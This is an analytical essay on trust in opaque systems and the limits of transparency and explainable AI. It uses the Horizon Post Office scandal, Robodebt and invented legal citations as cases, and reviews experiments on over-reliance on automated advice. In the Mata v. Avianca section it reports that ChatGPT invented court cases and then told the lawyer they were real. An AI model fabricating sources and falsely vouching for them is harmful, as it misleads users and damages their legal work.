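In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) made the best-known case that openness can fail to prevent deception. She argued that transparency destroys secrecy, but the real enemy of trust is deception, and people can deceive in public. Publication may even encourage deception. For example, a head teacher who expects strangers to read a reference has a reason to make it bland. So much information is also published that somebody has to sort it, and readers then have to trust whoever does.

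Source code is harder to distort than a reference because it has to run, though outsiders still need some assurance that the published code is the code in use. Much of what companies disclose about their systems, however, is ordinary prose about purposes, tests and known faults. O'Neill's warning applies fully to this prose, because employees write it knowing that customers and lawyers will read it.

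O'Neill also observed that distrust seemed to have grown in the same years as openness. This is weak evidence, and her argument about incentives is better without it. Earlier in the lectures, she herself doubts that polls show a real loss of trust, because people who tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations.

O'Neill proposed giving people information that they can trace to a source and check. She also called for "intelligent accountability", in which professionals answer to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess their work. Applied to software, her approach would favour claims that an outsider can test. A mapping company that says it takes accuracy seriously has disclosed nothing useful. If it says that it last updated the roads in one county on 3 March, a resident who knows that a bridge there closed in February can check whether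 the map shows the closure. Checkable claims reduce the effort needed to verify what a company says, whereas a larger volume of disclosure may well increase it.

### What perfect disclosure leaves unsolved

O'Neill worried that experts would invent reasons to give the public. In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that honesty can have a worse result, because experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow. The public then loses the expert judgement it needed. His example is Charity Navigator, a watchdog that for years ranked charities largely by the share of donations that reached the people they served. Donors found the figure sensible, and charities responded by cutting overheads. Beyond a certain point, these cuts left them unable to hire the specialists they needed or pay staff properly.

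Nguyen accepts that transparency fights corruption and bias, and thinks its benefits outweigh its drawbacks where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. His worry resembles the claim that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin calls a myth, but both authors could be right. Simple rules may capture nearly all the useful information in a table of ages and past offences, but no published ratio can capture the years of experience a charity worker draws on.

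One solution, which O'Neill proposed, is for experts to answer to other experts. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) agree that disclosure achieves little without a critical and informed audience, but they show that such an audience is hard to assemble. Few people have the skill to review a complicated model, and those who do may share its assumptions. For example, the United States Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2, a British simulation model, because it used the same type of model. When it did the review, it was unlikely to question that type of model for the same reason. Reviewers may also need months to work through a model that its owners update every week.

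Without such an audience, openness can make people less critical. The 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions, was open-source, so anyone could inspect it. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. People seem to have assumed that because the model was open-source, somebody else had checked it. The evidence is only the developers' impression of one model, but the mechanism is plausible, and the effect might be stronger when the disclosure looks more complete and honest. The obvious remedy is to publish who has reviewed the system and what they found, so that people can see if nobody has reviewed it.

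A different difficulty arises when people do read what an organisation discloses. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people use the feeling of having understood something as a signal to stop investigating it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can't investigate everything to the bottom, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough.
2. Confusion tells them to keep going, and a sense of clarity tells them that they can stop.
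3. The sense of clarity can occur without understanding, because it comes from things like ease of reading and the feeling that facts have fallen into place.
4. Anyone who can produce that feeling can therefore end an inquiry before it reaches the flaws.

Some psychological research supports the third step. People more readily believe statements in a legible typeface, for example, and ideas they have met before. Nguyen thinks ease of thinking is a fair guide where most statements are true. It fails when someone designs a statement to be easy to accept, and a designer who doesn't care about accuracy has more freedom to do that. An oversimplified metric can have the same effect even if nobody intends harm. People correct their mistakes when failure is obvious, as when a bridge falls down, but many subjects have no such test.

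Nguyen's own cases are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics, but his argument extends easily to AI. A loan officer who sees three tidy reasons beside a recommendation may feel that she has understood it and move on. A faithful explanation could have this effect as easily as a false one, so the objection applies even if disclosure is perfect. Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. It also allows for the opposite effect, since a loan officer who saw the applicant's postcode given as the main reason for refusal might be puzzled and look further. On his view, an explanation helps when it leaves people confused about the right things, which is a difficult goal for designers whose customers want clarity.

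### Five assumptions behind explainable AI

These doubts have led some researchers to give up on explaining opaque models to users at all. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper whose several dozen contributors come from universities and technology companies, direct their criticism at explanations that developers add to complex models afterwards in order to calibrate users' trust. They leave interpretable models out of the attack. In their view, the field depends on five false assumptions:

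1. Explanations of a model's inner workings are always necessary or beneficial for trust.
2. AI systems reason in ways that resemble human reasoning and scientific method.
3. Computation from data is a major part of how both people and AI systems come to know things. (The researchers hold that people learn mostly by communicating with one another.)
4. Explainable AI can produce reliable knowledge by itself, without continuing checks by human experts.
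5. Explanations can calibrate users' trust.

A defender of transparency doesn't need every assumption on this list. Hardly anyone needs to believe the first as worded, since a defender can say that explanations help sometimes. A bank that shows feature weights to its loan officers isn't committed to the second, because a weight of minus 5 for missed payments doesn't imply that the model thinks like a banker. The third and fourth are theories of knowledge, and a developer could use the same tools while rejecting both. The fifth is the central assumption. Whether it is false depends on how people behave when they see explanations, so it has to be tested in experiments.

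Afroogh and colleagues also offer a logical argument that explaining an opaque model (M1) with a simpler one (M2) undermines itself. If M2 represents M1 completely and faithfully, M1 is already interpretable and nobody needs M2. If M2 falls short, people need a third model, M3, to explain how M2 relates to M1. If M3 succeeds, the arrangement is unnecessary. If it falls short, people need M4, and so on without end. They liken this to Russell's paradox, the contradiction in the idea of a set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

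The comparison with Russell's set doesn't hold, because the contradiction there comes from asking whether the set belongs to itself, and no such question arises about M2. Finding an M2 that was both exact and simple would be a success, even if it meant throwing M1 away. The regress need not begin either, because people can test an incomplete M2 without explaining it. They can count how often it agrees with M1, or change an input that is decisive in M2 and see whether M1's output changes. A trade-off that the paper describes elsewhere, and also calls a paradox, does survive these objections. Faithful accounts of a complex model tend to be too complicated for users, and readable ones tend to leave out or misstate what the model does. This problem is serious, though its size varies from case to case.

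They propose instead that qualified experts test and certify what a system produces. They compare it to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades on the basis of clinical trials, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. This approach relies on a track record instead of an explanation, and it fits Hardwig's view that people can reasonably defer to someone who holds the evidence. It also needs a different kind of transparency, because patients and doctors can rely on a trial only if its results are public.

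### What transparency does for different people

Kroll suggests asking who needs to learn what. Users, such as a judge with a risk score or a driver with a navigation app, have to decide whether to act on one output, usually in a hurry. They probably gain most from brief facts about the system's limits, such as that the score ignores the current charge or that the map is three years old. The full code is nearly useless to them. Explanations of single outputs are meant to serve these users, but they are also the form of transparency that can do the most damage if they misstate how the system reached its output or give a false sense of clarity.

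Affected people, such as defendants and loan applicants, may never see the system. They need to know that it exists, what data it holds about them and why it decided as it did, and some laws require organisations to tell them part of this. They need a faithful explanation more than a readable one. If a refused applicant is told that income was the main reason when it was an old address, she will appeal on the wrong point. Even a true reason is of little use unless someone has the power to change the decision. Because each applicant sees only her own case, she cannot tell whether the lender refuses people like her more often than others.

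Auditors have the strongest claim to access because they can look across many cases. They need inputs, outputs, results and design records. Because they can receive these in confidence, their access avoids most of the harms of publication. Kroll warns that an audit can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's whole mechanism, although it can often show that the system is causing harm. Such a finding changes nothing if the responsible authority ignores it.

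Developers usually have the code already, so secrecy is rarely the obstacle for them. Explanation tools can help them find faults, and Afroogh and colleagues concede that this is where the tools have been most useful. But the tools can also leave developers with both the model and the explanation to debug. In one study of a model that assigned protocols for brain scans, heat maps highlighted words that the model depended on, as shown by a large drop in accuracy when those words were removed. But medical reviewers found that the maps often missed clinically important words. The heat maps couldn't show whether the model was using the wrong words, the maps were misleading, or the removal test was too narrow.

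Developers can also lack knowledge that no tool will recover from the code. In Kemper and Kolkman's project, a Pensim2 developer said that the spreadsheets made sense, but that it was a mystery where the numbers in them came from. The developer knew little more than that a statistical regression had produced them. This person could see everything in the model, but the answer had to come from whoever ran the regression, or from a note they might have left.

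## Case records: Post Office accounts, Australian welfare debts and invented court citations

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting network, was too large and too closed for anyone working in a branch to understand. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, depended on simple division. The chatbots that have given lawyers non-existent court cases are very opaque, but a lawyer can check within minutes whether a case is real. People wrongly relied on all three, so the difficulty of understanding a system is a separate problem from the difficulty of checking its output.

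| Case | Could an outsider follow the system? | What would expose a wrong output? | Who could do that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | No | The full transaction and error logs | Fujitsu, and the Post Office if it asked |
| Robodebt | Yes, once someone described it | Payslips for each fortnight | The welfare recipient, if she had kept them |
| Invented citations | No | A search of a legal database | Any lawyer |

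### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. Most users were subpostmasters, self-employed operators who often kept a post office counter inside their own shop. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated from these records how much money the branch should hold. The subpostmaster then counted the money there. If the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay it.

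This calculation depended on accurate records. In October 2015, the subpostmistress at Dalmellington, in Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The confirmation screen stayed up after she pressed the key, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The system showed that the smaller branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing although no cash had been lost. Fujitsu searched its records and found more than a hundred similar duplicates from the previous five years.

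That operator could at least see that something odd had happened, but a fault that Fujitsu investigated in 2010 was much harder to notice. If an operator cancelled at a particular point while closing the branch's accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central records. The operator would think the books balanced while head office's figures showed they didn't. The fault affected about 60 branches.

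### Who could see the records, and what operators heard

Subpostmasters could print reports of their own branch's transactions but could not see Fujitsu's full audit log or its list of known errors. Post Office staff could request audit log data, but they had to pay for requests above an annual allowance and often worked from a summary instead.

Horizon's summary data could be misleading. In 2012, a lost connection interrupted a customer's phone bill payment of about £76 at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, and Horizon automatically reversed the transaction. In the summary data, the subpostmaster appeared to have reversed it himself, and an investigator had to check the fuller log to find out that the software had done it. With a larger sum, the same ambiguity could have made an honest subpostmaster appear guilty of theft.

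Many operators later testified that when they rang the helpline about a shortfall, the staff told them that nobody else was having this problem. That was untrue, and because they didn't know about the other cases, each operator had reason to think that the fault was hers. From 2005, operators also couldn't dispute a shortfall on screen. To move into the next accounting period, they had to pay the money or accept the sum as a debt, and could challenge it only afterwards, by phone. Some declared cash that they did not have so that they could keep trading, and the Post Office then charged them with false accounting.

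Subpostmasters used Horizon every day and were often the first to doubt it. Those who over-trusted it were mostly investigators, lawyers and judges who never used the system but had the power to act on its figures.

The Post Office could bring criminal cases without the police or the state prosecution service, and it brought most of the Horizon cases itself. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the total at over 900. Seema Misra, a defendant who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped it would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

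### What the High Court and the public inquiry found

About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was sound to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

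The Post Office's expert witness had defended Horizon with statistics. The system had produced around three million monthly branch accounts, and he calculated that known bugs, spread over all of them, could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the assumptions behind the calculation. But even with sound assumptions, a low overall error rate would not have established whether a particular defendant was guilty.

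Suppose a system produces a million monthly accounts, a bug creates a large false shortfall in 100 of them, and theft causes a large shortfall in another 100. The bug leaves 99.99% of accounts untouched, but investigators look only at the 200 with a large shortfall, and half of those shortfalls are false. If theft were rarer than the bug, most of the suspects would be innocent. A system's reliability across all its output is therefore weak evidence of its reliability in the cases that look suspicious, which are the only ones prosecutors see.

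Court cases and inquiries can make organisations hand over documents and can question the people who wrote them, so they can uncover motives that a laboratory experiment would miss. Notes from a 2010 meeting about the disappearing discrepancies show staff worried that publicity about the fault would make branches lose confidence in Horizon and might affect legal cases in which operators disputed the data. In the first volume of his public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the retired judge Wyn Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. Accounting errors thus led to convictions partly because people had reasons not to look for them.

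Money probably mattered as well as reputation. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records Lord Beamish telling the Lords on 10 March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon. He also described Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks without a network. The Post Office first told campaigners that it had no information about Capture, and by the time of the debate it was opposing the first Capture appeal. If Beamish is right that Capture was faulty too, an organisation that assumed its software was right could do similar damage with a much simpler system.

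### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales once required supporting proof before admitting computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that either the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

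In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Computers were becoming too complex for parties to certify easily, and the Commission quoted with approval the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrectly entered data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied an older common-law presumption instead. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a court presumes that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If the defendant can show that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

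The lawyer Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces the presumption to mechanical instruments and argues that it fits software badly. A stopped clock shows everyone the wrong time and a worn scale tends to misweigh everything, but software can handle a million transactions perfectly and fail on the next because two events happened in an unusual order. The Law Commission's reasoning left out faults like the 2010 Horizon one, which was neither obvious nor a typing error. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* also attributes the presumption to mistaken conclusions by the Commission. It adds that, as emerged in August 2025, the courts' own administration had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear from view or be lost.

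A defendant can displace the presumption only with some evidence that the system may have failed, but the prosecutor or its supplier holds the records that would contain that evidence. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who answered for the government in the Lords, accepted that this could be an "enormous obstacle", according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*.

### Was the presumption to blame?

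The Ministry of Justice has replied to critics that the Horizon convictions came from a failure to disclose evidence, not from the presumption. Prosecutors in England and Wales must already give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine their case. If the Post Office had handed over the error logs, defendants could have used them to rebut the presumption, and many of the cases would have collapsed.

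The Court of Appeal's judgment of April 2021, which quashed 39 subpostmasters' convictions, gives this reply considerable support. The court found that the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew were so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to the court's conscience. It also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss unless the accused could show otherwise.

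Section 69 also might not have stopped the prosecutions. In 1993, the House of Lords decided in *R v Shephard* that a witness who was familiar with a computer's operation could satisfy the section without being a computer expert. In that case, a store detective testified that the shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee could presumably have said much the same of Horizon. In the February 2026 debate that Westminster Brief reports, one peer described a postmistress in Northumberland who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. One case, as told by a campaigner, is thin evidence, but it suggests that section 69 did not always prevent wrongful convictions.

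But the presumption makes the duty to disclose less effective, so the reply is wrong to treat them as independent. Prosecutors who can presume that a system works don't have to ask the supplier about its faults, as they would if they had to prove it worked, and they can't disclose faults they never learn about. The duty to disclose also depends on the honesty of the party that stands to lose by it. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had its own reasons to protect Horizon. The failure to disclose seems to have been the more direct cause of the convictions, but the presumption made that failure easier to commit and harder to notice. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so neither side tested the software in their cases.

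### Attempts to change the rule

The government ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. The Ministry of Justice proposed to treat evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, differently from evidence that a device merely captures, such as a text message or a photograph. It would have put breathalyser readings in the second group even though a breathalyser calculates its result, which shows how awkward the distinction is. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, suggested scaling the scrutiny to the complexity of the system. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, thought courts should not assume that computers work. It wanted parties to demonstrate that they do, through regular review and by disclosing the technical standards a system meets.

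By February 2026, the government had announced no decision, and Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Levitt objected that it was too broad, because criminal courts receive text messages, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts every day, and a duty to prove that every computer had worked could bring them to a standstill. Two earlier ministers had made much the same objection. Baroness Kidron argued instead that if nearly all cases depend on computer evidence, it matters even more that the law doesn't simply assume the evidence is right.

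In March, Chakrabarti returned with a narrower amendment, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the fear of a standstill, because most text messages would go through unchallenged. But it would still have left much to judges, and one who believed that computers don't make mistakes could have ruled a challenge unreasonable. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, read out comparisons that the minister had sent him. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts require systems to pass formal tests. He pointed out that criminal justice in such countries had not come to a standstill.

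Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because Levitt preferred to deal with the matter through the rules of court. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility", which falls well short of abolishing the presumption. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. They approved an adjusted draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

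The draft did not become law with the next batch of changes. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, do not cover hearsay or computer evidence. In the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also part of the common law, so rules of court may not be able to change it either.

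Better rules could still require a prosecutor to say early which system produced a figure and what is known about the system's faults. They would have to answer Kidron's question from March about how a person facing false computer evidence could make her case without proper access to the system that produced it. Explaining Horizon to Misra would have done little for her, because she needed someone independent to search the logs.

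### Robodebt: a simple rule that was wrong

Under Robodebt, which had no hidden bug, Australia's welfare department compared the earnings people had reported with the annual income figures their employers had sent to the tax office. If the figures didn't match, it asked the person to explain, often about work from several years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the department spread the tax office figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year, and recalculated their benefits as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

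The law, however, based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work. A woman might earn $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

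| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | none (she did not claim) | $500 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | none | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit according to averaging | none | $300 |

Her annual income is $13,000, or $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. Averaging gives her $500 of earnings in fortnights when she had none, and cuts her benefit for each of those fortnights by half of $400, or $200. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe $2,600, although she reported everything correctly and received what the law allowed.

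Anyone who saw this calculation worked out could find the mistake. Journalists and welfare groups explained it publicly within months of the scheme's full launch in 2016, but the government kept using averaging until November 2019. When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

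Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's 2023 report explained how such a simple error lasted so long. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left this advice out and implied that no change in the law was needed. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, but it continued the practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn of them.

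Some of the officials had advice that the method was unlawful and a promise of large savings, so over-trust does not explain their conduct. The people who misplaced their trust were those who took the department's word. Recipients paid debts they didn't owe because they assumed that a government department had calculated them correctly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in 2017 that the system could calculate debts accurately if people entered complete information. This was true but incomplete, because averaging was used for people who had not supplied that information. The Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme.

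Robodebt weakens the hope that interpretable models will prevent over-trust. Rudin argues for such models because people can examine the calculation and find its errors. People did find Robodebt's error, but they could not make the department correct it. The department's early letters also failed to say clearly that it was averaging income. A plain statement might have prompted more people to look for payslips, which would have helped those who still had them. For everyone else, the problem remained that the department demanded proof from recipients when the law required the department to prove the debt. The Post Office had treated subpostmasters in much the same way.

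### Court cases that never happened

In 2023, Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Steven Schwartz, who researched the brief, had taken the cases from ChatGPT, which invented them along with quotations and docket numbers.

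According to Judge Kevin Castel's ruling of June 2023, the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese* in the database he normally used and supposed that it might be unpublished. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it had answered that it was. The lawyers then sent the court extracts that ChatGPT had written. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. He also suggested that he might have treated them differently if they had admitted the problem when Avianca raised it.

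Schwartz said he had not understood that ChatGPT could make cases up. He thought it was a kind of search engine, which would make a gap in the database a more likely explanation for a missing case than an invention. This resembles Nguyen's description of a trusting person who comes across a reason for doubt and explains it away. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases, but this was not an independent check.

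The lawyer who cited *Varghese*, a case invented by a chatbot, would have learned more from a few minutes in a courthouse library than from tracing every calculation behind the name. A warning that the tool sometimes invents cases would also have been far more useful. But that warning has been in the news and in professional guidance for years, and lawyers still file invented cases. Checking each case takes little time, but a lawyer who uses a chatbot to save time has a reason to skip the check.

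These errors came to light quickly. Avianca's lawyers had a strong motive to look up the cases and needed nobody's permission to do so. In the Horizon trials, the defence had just as strong a motive but no access to the logs. An opponent who can check the output seems to offer better protection than a user who is supposed to check it, at least when the opponent has the time and money. Someone representing herself against a large firm may not know where to look up the citations.

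Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It passed 500 cases in November 2025, when he was adding two or three a day, up from about two a week early that year. The cases come from many countries and involve professionals as well as people without lawyers. In the February 2026 Lords debate, a peer said that civil courts everywhere had recognised the problem and were dealing with it through formal directions to lawyers, in some cases very quickly.

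These figures show that the *Mata* case was not isolated, but they don't show how often lawyers who use AI fail to check its output. The database contains only invented citations that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings drew on AI and contained no false citations, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The rise might mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents now know to look for false citations. The 900 Horizon prosecutions and the 433,000 Robodebt claims have a similar limitation, because inquiries follow disasters and never examine systems that nobody had reason to complain about. For citations, researchers could estimate fairly easily how often filings contain false ones by sampling filings at random and looking up every case they cite.

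## Experiments and surveys: reliance on advice people cannot check

Experiments let researchers study over-trust without waiting for a disaster, as they must with an inquiry. They decide beforehand when a system will be wrong and count everyone who follows its wrong advice. In the simplest experiments, they show people a system's output without explanation and record what people do with it.

### Missed events and wrong commands

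In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described an early experiment of this kind. Students steered a simple simulated aircraft while watching several gauges. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right.

Sometimes the aid gave no alert when a gauge showed a problem. Students with the aid missed about 41% of these events, an error of omission, while those without it missed about 3%. At other times the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, an error of commission. Professional airline pilots made both kinds of error in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998.

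Errors of omission are easy to overlook because nobody follows advice when they happen. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* made one when they took the lack of an alarm to mean that the ship was on course. The students could have caught every failure with a glance, since their gauges were in plain view. But they were busy steering, and the aid seems to have given them a reason not to look.

### A robot that had already got lost

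People can keep trusting a system after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to follow a robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit the volunteers had not used, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

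The researchers then tested stranger robot failures on a few people. In one test, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture across the doorway and no visible exit. Only two of the six participants left the way they had come in.

The main result is less alarming than it sounds. The robot pointed to a real exit, so following it did no harm. Its sign identified it as an emergency guide, and the volunteers could reasonably suppose that whoever put it there had given it the locations of the exits. In Giddens's terms, they may have trusted the institution behind the robot more than the robot. And because everyone followed it, the experiment could not show whether the earlier failure had made anyone more hesitant. The dark-room result is better evidence of over-trust, but it comes from only six people.

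### Aversion and appreciation

A year earlier, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had reported almost the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants made forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there, and could tie a bonus either to a person's forecasts or to those of a statistical model. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to tie their bonus to it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Their under-reliance on the model cost them money.

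Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore then found what they called *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to estimate something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. Researchers score such revisions by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. In one experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.45 when the researchers said the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they said the same advice came from other people.

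The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also chose to bet on it. If aversion comes from seeing errors, people will rarely be averse to a system whose errors stay hidden. This may partly explain why subpostmasters doubted Horizon before judges did.

In *Humans Rely More on Algorithms Than Social Influence as a Task Becomes More Difficult* (2021), Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson had about 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs, with suggestions from either an algorithm or other people. Participants relied more on the algorithm as the crowds grew, according to Science 2.0's *What Skynet?* (2021). In that article, Schecter said people expect computers to be good at counting. He worried that they may also expect computers to be good at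 loan decisions, because those involve a lot of numbers too.

It is mostly sensible to rely more on an algorithm to estimate the size of larger crowds, because a person's own guess gets worse as the crowd grows. Participants discounted bad advice more heavily when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to other people. The experiment is therefore evidence that people rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder, but weak evidence that they rely on them too much.

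### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

Most of these experiments made people answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also let people decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

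In the first experiment, people who could consult the LLM declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who could not. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded answers, all of which were wrong. In that experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a search engine's summary.

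| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second study, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third study, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third study, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth study, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth study, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

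In the groups without payment, taken together, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports this drop alongside the one from 44% to 3%, but the two come from different sets of participants.

The fall in correct answers matters more than the fall in "I don't know" because, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, it means some people must have given up an answer they had or could have reached. If people had used the AI only where they had no idea, wrong answers would have replaced "I don't know", and people would have kept the answers they already knew. In the third study, paid participants without AI got 32% of the questions wrong, and those with AI got 76% wrong. On these averages, participants would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it under the payment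 rule.

The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Participants' confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, that the AI left the threshold where it was and raised people's confidence above it. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever a person thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so given what they believed, most of them were right to answer. Those without AI averaged 37.7 and yet declined only 21% of the time, which suggests that they guessed too often. If the AI raised confidence and not willingness to guess, telling people to be readier to admit ignorance would not help much, because they didn't think they were ignorant.

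There are other reasons for caution. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. Their expectations presumably came from everyday use, and newer models often got all but the hardest of the six questions right. Following the advice was over-reliance on each of these questions, but it was not necessarily careless. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the suspended judgement in the group without AI could have been boredom among people earning a base fee of 30 pence. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so the drop may not be specific to AI.

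### Wrong answers that people could have caught

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Anyone who doubts an answer to a puzzle like this can check it in a few seconds by working it through.

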